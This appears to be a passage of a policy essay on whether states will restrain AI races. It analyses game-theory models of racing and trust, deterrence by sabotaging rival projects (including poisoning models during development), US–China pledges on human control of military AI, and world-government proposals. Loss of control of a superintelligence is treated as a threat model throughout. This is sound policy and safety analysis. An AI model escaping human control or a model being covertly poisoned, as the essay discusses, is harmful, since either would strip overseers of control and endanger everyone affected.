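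But the harm was slight. The visa applications did not succeed, and companies lost time and money to the attacks but suffered little physical damage. An incident that killed people would put far more pressure on politicians, and the lockdowns of 2020 show how much governments will impose at home when they see people dying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute, expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

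A deadly incident would not automatically meet the third condition. Officials who regard loss of control as a product defect could respond to a worse case with larger fines and stricter audits. A run of harmless incidents might make this response more likely, because people would learn that such things happen and that companies fix them. But each incident also leaves behind draft bills, as well as investigators and legislators who know the subject, and a suddenly frightened government could draw on them. If Congress passed at least the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act before the next serious incident, the president could order a halt within days. Without them, he would have to improvise, and the most readily available options are his administration's existing measures, under which it asks companies to report accidents and lets them keep operating.

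## Whether competition between states drives or restrains military AI

The argument that frightened governments will restrain AI holds only if they act together instead of racing. Officials may favour restraint because they fear that a superintelligence could escape control no matter who built it. But they can fear at the same time that a rival will build one that obeys its owner, which gives them a reason to race.

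Fear of a rival can start a race that nobody wants. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to do the same. For example, if the United States builds an AI system that tracks submarines to protect its fleet, the system might also find the submarines carrying the nuclear missiles that China relies on to retaliate if attacked. China cannot tell which use the Americans intend, so it builds more missiles or prepares to launch them faster. The Americans then take this as proof that they needed the system.

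The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Both conditions may hold for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore each conclude that it would win a war. Some analysts also expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, for example by making it easier to invent biological weapons.

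### A game between two states

A simple game shows when fear leads to restraint. All its numbers are illustrative. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or halt. Winning is worth 1 to a state, a rival's win is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both halt, each gets 0.8. If both race, each wins half the time, so with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe the race is worth

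$$0.7 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.525.$$

| Risk if one races / if both race | Racing alone | Both racing | Halting alone | Both halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 30% / 50% | 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 50% / 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

At the lowest risk, each state does better by racing, whether its rival races or halts. If the rival halts, racing yields a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0.8, and if the rival races, 0.525 instead of 0.45. Both therefore race and get 0.525, although both would prefer the 0.8 from a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to halt would do little to prevent this, because each state would gain by breaking it.

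At the highest level of risk, halting is better for a state whatever its rival does, so it would refuse to race even if its rival were not racing.

At the middle risk, a state should halt if its rival halts and race if its rival races, which is a trust dilemma. The state does not have to be certain of its rival. If $q$ is the chance that the rival halts, halting is better when

$$0.8q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.7q + 0.375(1-q),$$

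or $q > 0.2$. A less frightened state needs more reassurance. With risks of 22 and 42 percent, it should halt only if it is about 69 percent sure that its rival will. Trust and verification are therefore decisive when governments are moderately frightened. Calm governments would race even if inspectors assured them that the rival had stopped, and terrified ones would halt without the assurance.

Enough hostility between states can cancel much of the restraint that comes from fearing the technology. Suppose each state thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, and so values it at 0 instead of 0.5. Even at the highest risk, a state that expects its rival to race will now race too, because racing is worth 0.1 and halting is worth 0. A joint halt is still possible, but it again depends on trust.

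The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the middle figures and the other believes the lowest, the less worried state will race, and the more worried state will then do better by racing too. Alarming one government is therefore not enough unless it becomes worried enough to stop even if the other continues.

### Whether rivals can stop once they have started

The heads of two leading AI companies have described their situation as something like a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what would let two rivals stop.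 Their model is about firms, but they suggest it may also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop, and it cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the technology also brings a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. If $\pi$ is a firm's profit, $t$ the level its technology has reached and $\lambda$ the risk of disaster per unit of time, a firm level with its rival prefers to stop once

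$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial t} \le \lambda(t),$$

assuming that its rival stands still. For example, the firm should continue if another month of work would raise profits by 2 percent at a 1 percent risk of disaster, and stop if the figures were the other way round.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and no longer have a good reason to continue. If firms find out too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster occurs, because each expects the other to continue.

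Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The danger is already high enough that each would stop if the other did. With little trust, both firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

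Faster detection does not always help in this version. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may prefer to wait until it sees its rival stop. Stopping early becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still.

The model is too optimistic about states in one respect, because a government that halts a programme can restart it. Each side would have to keep watching the other, since seeing it stop once would not be enough. A government might also have reasons other than profit to continue, such as prestige or the survival of its leader.

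### How much care racers take

States that race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

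A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two-state game values a rival's win at 0.5, which corresponds to $e = 0.5$. Skill mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when $\mu$ is small.

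Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth $s - s(1 - e) = se$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it now bears an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

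$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The chance of disaster is therefore $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. It rises with more teams or more enmity and falls as skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

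| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team takes risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind. Once teams have some information, whether more of it makes them safer depends on how hostile they are to each other.

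More teams can make the race safer. When $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 5$ and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The finding about information is compatible with the importance of verification because the two models concern different knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps to learn quickly that a rival has stopped, for example from an inspector who confirms that a site is idle. Armstrong and colleagues assume that nobody can stop, so a team can only learn how close the race is, and a spy's report that the rival is three months behind could do harm.

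Specialists in international security disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes both views on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps fears the long period before AGI, when governments must guess what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, so Brundage's is stronger if competition makes rivals more secretive.

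### Whether racing defeats itself

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Without defending either assumption, they argue that if both are true, a country that races risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

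They argue that an American project could lead to war because China would see it as an attempt to end its ability to retaliate. China might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win the race itself. But if China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and such a large project would be hard to hide. If China expected to win, it would be so close behind that the United States could spare no time for safety.

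James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to race. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a state with reason to race also has reason to fear war. A third contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a weapon. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could still start a war.

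They argue first that a machine that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it, which is hard to dispute. They also think that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved slowly, rivals would catch up or intervene, so only a sudden jump could give one country such a lead, and a sudden jump would leave little time to develop controls. This is plausible, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, so someone who expects today's safety methods to keep working could accept the argument and still want to race.

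Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational country would build a superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead, at a 10 percent risk to everyone. By the same reasoning, an agreement would only have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent for the United States to prefer holding back.

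The third danger is a coup, which could happen even if the project succeeds. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This makes winning less attractive. If victory is worth 0.8 instead of 1 in the two-state game, racing alone at the lowest risk brings only 0.72, less than the 0.8 from a joint halt. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, even though the risk of catastrophe has not increased. The weakness of this argument is that the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who expect to hold the power.

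Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, a joint race 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should halt if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because joint restraint is assumed to be ten times as good as a joint race. A government that sees a smaller difference would want much better evidence that its rival will halt.

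Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That assumption has become less plausible because the companies trying to build superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public, so the civilian project and the dangerous one are largely the same. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work on dual-use technology Katzke and Futerman rely on, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and closely integrated, so inspectors would have to see a great deal that states want to keep secret.

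A bigger problem is that real governments may hold inconsistent beliefs. President Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, but he has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A government that believes in the benefits of winning but not in the danger will think it is in the top row of the table, where racing is always better. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that such a race would be a mistake, but a government could still make it.

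### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivalry could also restrain states without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because the victim would retaliate. A superintelligence would let its owner dominate other states, or endanger everyone if the owner lost control of it, so rivals have good reason to sabotage any project to build one before it is finished.

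*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the methods as a ladder of escalation. A state might begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model during development, known as "poisoning". In extreme cases it might destroy data centres or cut off the supply of chips. The threat alone could be enough to deter countries from provocative projects.

This idea is a real challenge to premise 1, because a state does not have to consent to sabotage as it does to inspections. It also uses fear of a rival to produce restraint. In the two-state game, racing alone at the lowest risk is worth 0.9, more than a joint halt. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability $k$ and leaves the racing state with only 0.5. Racing alone is then worse than a joint halt when

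$$0.9(1 - k) + 0.5k < 0.8,$$

or $k > 0.25$. A one-in-four chance of sabotage would therefore deter a state that had little fear of the technology, provided that its rival was not racing as well.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the alternatives to mutual sabotage would fail. They expect a voluntary moratorium to break down because armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking. They also argue that a national project to reach superintelligence first would need a huge site that satellites could find and an enemy could attack. They claim that mutual sabotage already describes the position of the AI powers, though governments would have to work to keep it stable.

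Deterrence works only if rivals detect an attempt in time. Large data centres are easy to see from above, but automated AI research inside them could look like ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can use espionage and give one another some view into their data centres. That might work, but it brings back a form of inspection and the fear of exposing targets.

Governments would also need to agree on what counts as an attempt, or at least make their own limits clear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people. Companies are moving gradually from assisted towards autonomous research, and there is no agreed way to measure how far they have gone. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but one that acted early might attack an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining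 such thresholds is one of the problems with no final technical solution, and recommend that states clearly communicate how they would escalate. Vague limits might still deter a cautious rival, which would stay well within them, but with a bolder rival they could lead to a war that neither side intended.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Cyberattacks would be less risky, but it is unclear whether they would do enough damage. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. But Rendall and colleagues say states might still risk escalation to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.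 They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war.

Secrecy makes escalation harder to control. Mueller points out that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, and so cannot credibly threaten to punish it. That makes sabotage less risky for the saboteur. But a government in a crisis might also blame its main rival for an engineer's mistake that looks like sabotage, or for an attack by a third country.

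Deterrence by sabotage also requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Mueller lists hardening and concealing them among the ways to prevent attacks, and any government would be tempted to do both. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed a similar problem by limiting missile defences, but AI powers have no such agreement.

History suggests that sabotage threatens weak states more than strong ones. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built large arsenals. By contrast, the Stuxnet computer worm and later air strikes damaged nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no bomb to retaliate with. The threat of sabotage might therefore stop a smaller country from building superintelligence, but it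 is less likely to stop the United States or China.

Deterrence, like a treaty, depends on fear. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive attack but also means that nobody would be ready to sabotage a dangerous project. If governments are as calm as premise 3 implies, they will neither sign a strict treaty nor deter each other by threatening sabotage.

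### The case for staying ahead

Many people who accept that a race is dangerous still want democracies to lead it. They fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could watch and coerce everyone and keep its rulers in power permanently. In 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a large American lead would also make AI safer. In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and could use its strength to negotiate an international safety system.

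The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives his argument some support. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety at

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with more room takes more precautions. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and doubling the lead raises this to 0.6. Halving the enmity has exactly the same effect, so better relations could make the leader as careful as a larger lead would. A policy that widened the lead but increased hostility in the same proportion would achieve nothing.

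Rendall and colleagues accept that permanent totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, but they doubt Aschenbrenner's plan. China might not wait while the United States gained the power to dictate terms, and an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator at home. A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The United States negotiated from a technological monopoly in 1946, when only it had nuclear weapons, and did not get an agreement.

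The argument for staying ahead is stronger as a precaution in case diplomacy fails. If no agreement is possible, it is better for the more careful side to have a few months to spare. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can also keep a general advantage in AI without rushing to superintelligence. Restricting a rival's supply of chips might preserve that advantage without speeding up research at home, though the rival would probably see this as hostile.

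It is also uncertain whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign of this in its public statements or conduct, and they see less secrecy than surrounded the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States, including technology companies that benefit from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

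Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese project, and China could start to race later. But if China is not racing now, an American sprint to beat it could prompt it to start. In the two-state game, at the middle level of risk, a state that would have halted if its rival had held back will race once it sees that rival racing.

### Military AI today

States are competing more openly over ordinary military AI than over superintelligence. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which it presented as an answer to the size of China's forces. China had already said in its 2019 defence white paper that warfare was moving towards the use of intelligent machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the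 Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

Speed creates its own security dilemma. If one army lets machines choose targets in seconds, an opponent that waits for human approval may lose its weapons before it can use them. Both may then automate, even if both would feel safer with slower systems. Two automated defences could also turn an error into a battle before anyone understood what had happened. Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way on the American stock market in 2010, wiping out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. Share prices soon recovered, but deaths in a war would be irreversible.

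The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine with authority to act on the report might have started a war. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear states falling behind might find such systems attractive.

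The United States and China have made some promises to keep people involved in military decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi reached a broader but unwritten understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff News (2026) quotes Bessent as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

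Bessent's wording does not specify which actions are "major" or what a person has to do to be involved. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within three seconds is involved, but may be adding nothing to the decision. Liao, who supports the understanding, expects that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The new US–China dialogue could work on these scenarios without either side having to reveal much about its own weapons.

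Wider international talks on autonomous weapons have been slow. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and because the convention's members decide by consensus, any of them can block a new one. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

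The leading military powers have also defined the problem in ways that place few limits on their own weapons. China has proposed banning only weapons that meet a strict set of conditions, including that nobody can switch them off once they have started, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. The Pentagon's 2023 policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack.

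Vaynman and Volpe suggest the more modest goal of making military AI recognisable. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that required military systems to use distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety procedures. Companies would have reason to join because members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. If it worked, the scheme would ease the part of the security dilemma that comes from not knowing what a system is for. It would be much less useful for frontier models, because an army can buy the same model that a company sells to everyone else.

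## Whether political unification would prevent dangerous military AI

Much of the pressure to build military AI comes from fear of other states. Political unification could remove that pressure by bringing rival states under one authority that commands their armed forces and can overrule the member states. It could end a race in military AI only if it included every state able to build dangerous systems, because the union would still have a reason to arm against any rival left outside.

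A world state would be a single government, democratic or not, with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere. A hegemon is a country so powerful that the others usually do what it wants, though they keep their own governments and armies. A treaty body with enforcement powers can punish states for breaking particular rules but leaves them independent in everything else. The UN Security Council is the closest existing example of such a body. It can order sanctions and authorise war, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions, so it cannot coerce the United States or China.

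The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a more abstract term, "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A world state would normally be a singleton. So would a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, and even a moral code might count if everybody followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A hegemon is not a singleton as long as another country could destroy it with nuclear weapons, but it might become one if AI gave it a decisive advantage. A treaty body is not a singleton while its strongest members can leave.

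### The case for a single authority

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent states may be unable to solve, such as dangerous arms races. States race partly because none can be sure that the others will stop, and a government responsible for all of them would not have that doubt. In the two-state game, a ruler who cared equally about both countries would halt both programmes even at the lowest level of risk.

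One authority could also stop a project anywhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five independent states can each build a superintelligence, and that each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging the danger and going ahead. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A single government that was just as fallible as each of the states it replaced would run a risk of only 10 percent, because it would make one decision instead of five.

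*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler 2025) extends the argument to human extinction in general. Jebari and Adler start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed that high, it would reach 84 percent over a thousand years, so people can expect a long future only if something lowers the risk permanently. Jebari and Adler think a "world system of governance" would lower it, by which they mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation easier. Great powers that no longer competed for security would have less reason to neglect safety to win an AI race, and they would trust each other enough to regulate the technology. The paper does not estimate how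 much the risk would fall.

Jebari and Adler's definition covers everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state, which they consider quite similar for the purpose of preventing extinction. The difference matters for military AI because the members of a loose union would keep their armies, and with them some reason to build AI weapons in case the union broke up. A world state would remove that reason but would itself hold overwhelming power. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work they discuss, prefers an intermediate arrangement in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

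Peace between governments would not be enough if small groups could build something equally dangerous. Bostrom argued in 2019 that the world might then need both strong global governance and policing that could stop almost any individual. As an illustration, he imagined everyone wearing a device that recorded them constantly while AI looked for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledged that such a system could protect despots and did not say whether the world should build it. Controlling AI does not require such surveillance while dangerous training needs enormous data centres. If training could ever be done on hardware that is easy to hide, a world state would have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the risk, just as separate states would.

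### Tokugawa Japan and Ming China

No world state has ever existed, but some governments have united a large territory, had little to fear from outside, and then let a technology lapse. Japan is the best-known example. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and local smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Guns helped three successive warlords unite the country. The second, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, completed the conquest in 1590 and invaded Korea two years later, so unification at first moved the war abroad. The third, Tokugawa Ieyasu, became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family held power until the 1860s.

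Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made what happened next famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the shoguns brought gunmakers under government control, orders dwindled, and Japan went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He thought that warriors resented a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and that a country so hard to invade could safely do without it.

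Historians have corrected much of this story. The shoguns and the regional lords kept their arsenals, and farmers owned many guns, which they used against wild boar and deer. In some areas the villages had more guns than the lord's castle. Armies bought fewer mainly because they had almost nobody to fight after 1638, when the shogunate crushed a large rebellion at Shimabara. But Japanese guns largely stopped improving. In the early nineteenth century, many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks much like those of 1600, though European armies had replaced theirs long before.

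The stagnation ended when Americans arrived with four warships in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate and its domestic rivals rushed to buy modern weapons abroad, and within 15 years the rivals had used theirs to overthrow the shogunate.

Ming China gave up its ocean-going fleets. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean, the first with more than 27,000 men, to collect tribute and display the dynasty's power. The emperor who began the voyages died in 1424, his successor suspended them, and after one more expedition the court ended them for good. The voyages were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern frontier, and many officials resented the palace eunuchs who ran the expeditions, including Zheng He. In divided Europe, no single court could have ended ocean exploration. The geographer Jared Diamond points out that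 Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

The Ming court ended the state's voyages, but merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, often illegally. After decades of smuggling and piracy, the government legalised much of their trade in 1567. The government also kept developing guns because it still had enemies to fight, and it copied Portuguese cannon in the 1520s. The historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese armies fell seriously behind European ones only during the long peace that began around 1760, after the next dynasty, the Qing, had defeated its main rivals. The gap became obvious when Britain attacked in 1839.

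These cases support the idea that weapons stagnate when a state has no serious rival. Japan's stagnation and China's later one both ended when foreigners who had kept competing arrived with better weapons. A world state would have no foreign rivals, so its restraint could in principle last much longer. It could end the race without giving up military AI, by keeping what it had and no longer improving it, much as the shoguns did with guns.

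The cases are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because neither government was trying to avoid a catastrophe. Each stopped paying for something it no longer much needed. A world state would still want AI to discover drugs and run factories, and companies already build frontier models mainly for paying customers. Peace would remove the military reason to build more capable AI but leave the commercial one. The world state would still have to decide to restrain its companies, though it would not have to worry about foreign companies overtaking them.

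### How a world state might come about

States could form a world state by agreement, and many people campaigned for one after the Second World War. The writer Emery Reves argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that wars would continue as long as sovereign nations existed. His book became a bestseller, and Albert Einstein endorsed it. In a 1946 Gallup poll, a majority of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control of all armed forces, including those of the United States. By 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American policy.

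The movement collapsed soon afterwards. The Soviet government regarded world government as a cover for American domination, and in 1947 four Soviet scientists told Einstein so in an open letter. American leaders did not intend to place their army under a body in which communist states would vote. Anti-communists were already calling the federalists disloyal when the Korean War began in 1950. Politicians then dropped the idea, and several state legislatures withdrew their endorsements. As with the Baruch Plan, the governments' fear of each other outweighed the public's fear of the bomb.

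Even friendly countries facing the same enemy have found it hard to merge their armies. Six West European governments signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. The six countries still have separate armies.

Superintelligence might also make it possible to create a world state by conquest. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be destructive and risky if opponents still had significant power. The prospect of ruling everyone else, or of being ruled, could also speed up the AI race. Japan was unified by conquest, and its armies' demand for guns fell only after the contenders had spent decades buying as many as they could. With AI, the contest is the most dangerous stage, so the peace that followed might come too late.

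The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable even if nobody sets out to create one. As Jebari and Adler summarise his reasoning, increasingly destructive weapons make independence dangerous, but the desire for recognition is a stronger force. People and nations want others to accept them as equals, and they sometimes risk their safety for it. A master gets little satisfaction from the respect of someone he considers inferior, and that person keeps resisting, so only mutual recognition is stable. States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and then band together against the few that still attack others. But any state can abandon such a system, so Wendt thinks people will eventually want a guaranteed right to recognition, which only a world state can enforce.

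The argument shows why unequal arrangements cause trouble, but not that the trouble must end in one government. Many neighbouring countries have recognised each other for generations without wanting to merge. Similar predictions have failed before. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham wrote that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with sole control of them. Almost 80 years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons and neither outcome has occurred.

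Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Even if he is right, that would be far too late for a danger that may be a few years away. A catastrophe could speed up unification, and Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But people survived those wars and founded new institutions, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors.

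### What a world state would still fear

A world state would have no foreign enemies, but it could still face revolts, especially from nations that had joined unwillingly. These could be larger than the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which killed at least 20 million people inside the Chinese empire, more than any war between states in that century. A world state would want AI to find conspirators, guard its buildings and fight rebels, though it might classify all of these uses as policing.

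These uses might not need superintelligence, but they would make tyranny easier. Dictators have always depended on large numbers of soldiers and police who could refuse to shoot. A ruler with obedient machines would need far fewer people to cooperate.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made the best-known case that a world government could become a lasting tyranny. In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. According to Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian states survive only if each leader hands power to an equally committed successor. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders see abroad weakens their commitment. A totalitarian world government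 would not face this threat because no free countries would be left. Caplan also considers any technology that helps solve the succession problem a great danger. AI that carried out a founder's wishes after the founder's death could be such a technology.

Ordinary people would have fewer ways to resist a world government. The Cato Institute points out that people harmed by one could not "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere else to go. The institute also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about national ones.

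Caplan concludes that unification may be a greater threat than the dangers it is supposed to prevent. That conclusion depends on how serious those dangers are. He wrote in 2008 that none of the dangers on his list, which included AI, clearly threatened people's lives more than air travel did, except nuclear war. Someone who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing extinction could accept Caplan's 5 percent chance of tyranny and still prefer a world government, if it would remove most of the danger. But Caplan's estimate is for the world as he expects it to develop, and the chance of tyranny would presumably be higher if states set out to create a world government.

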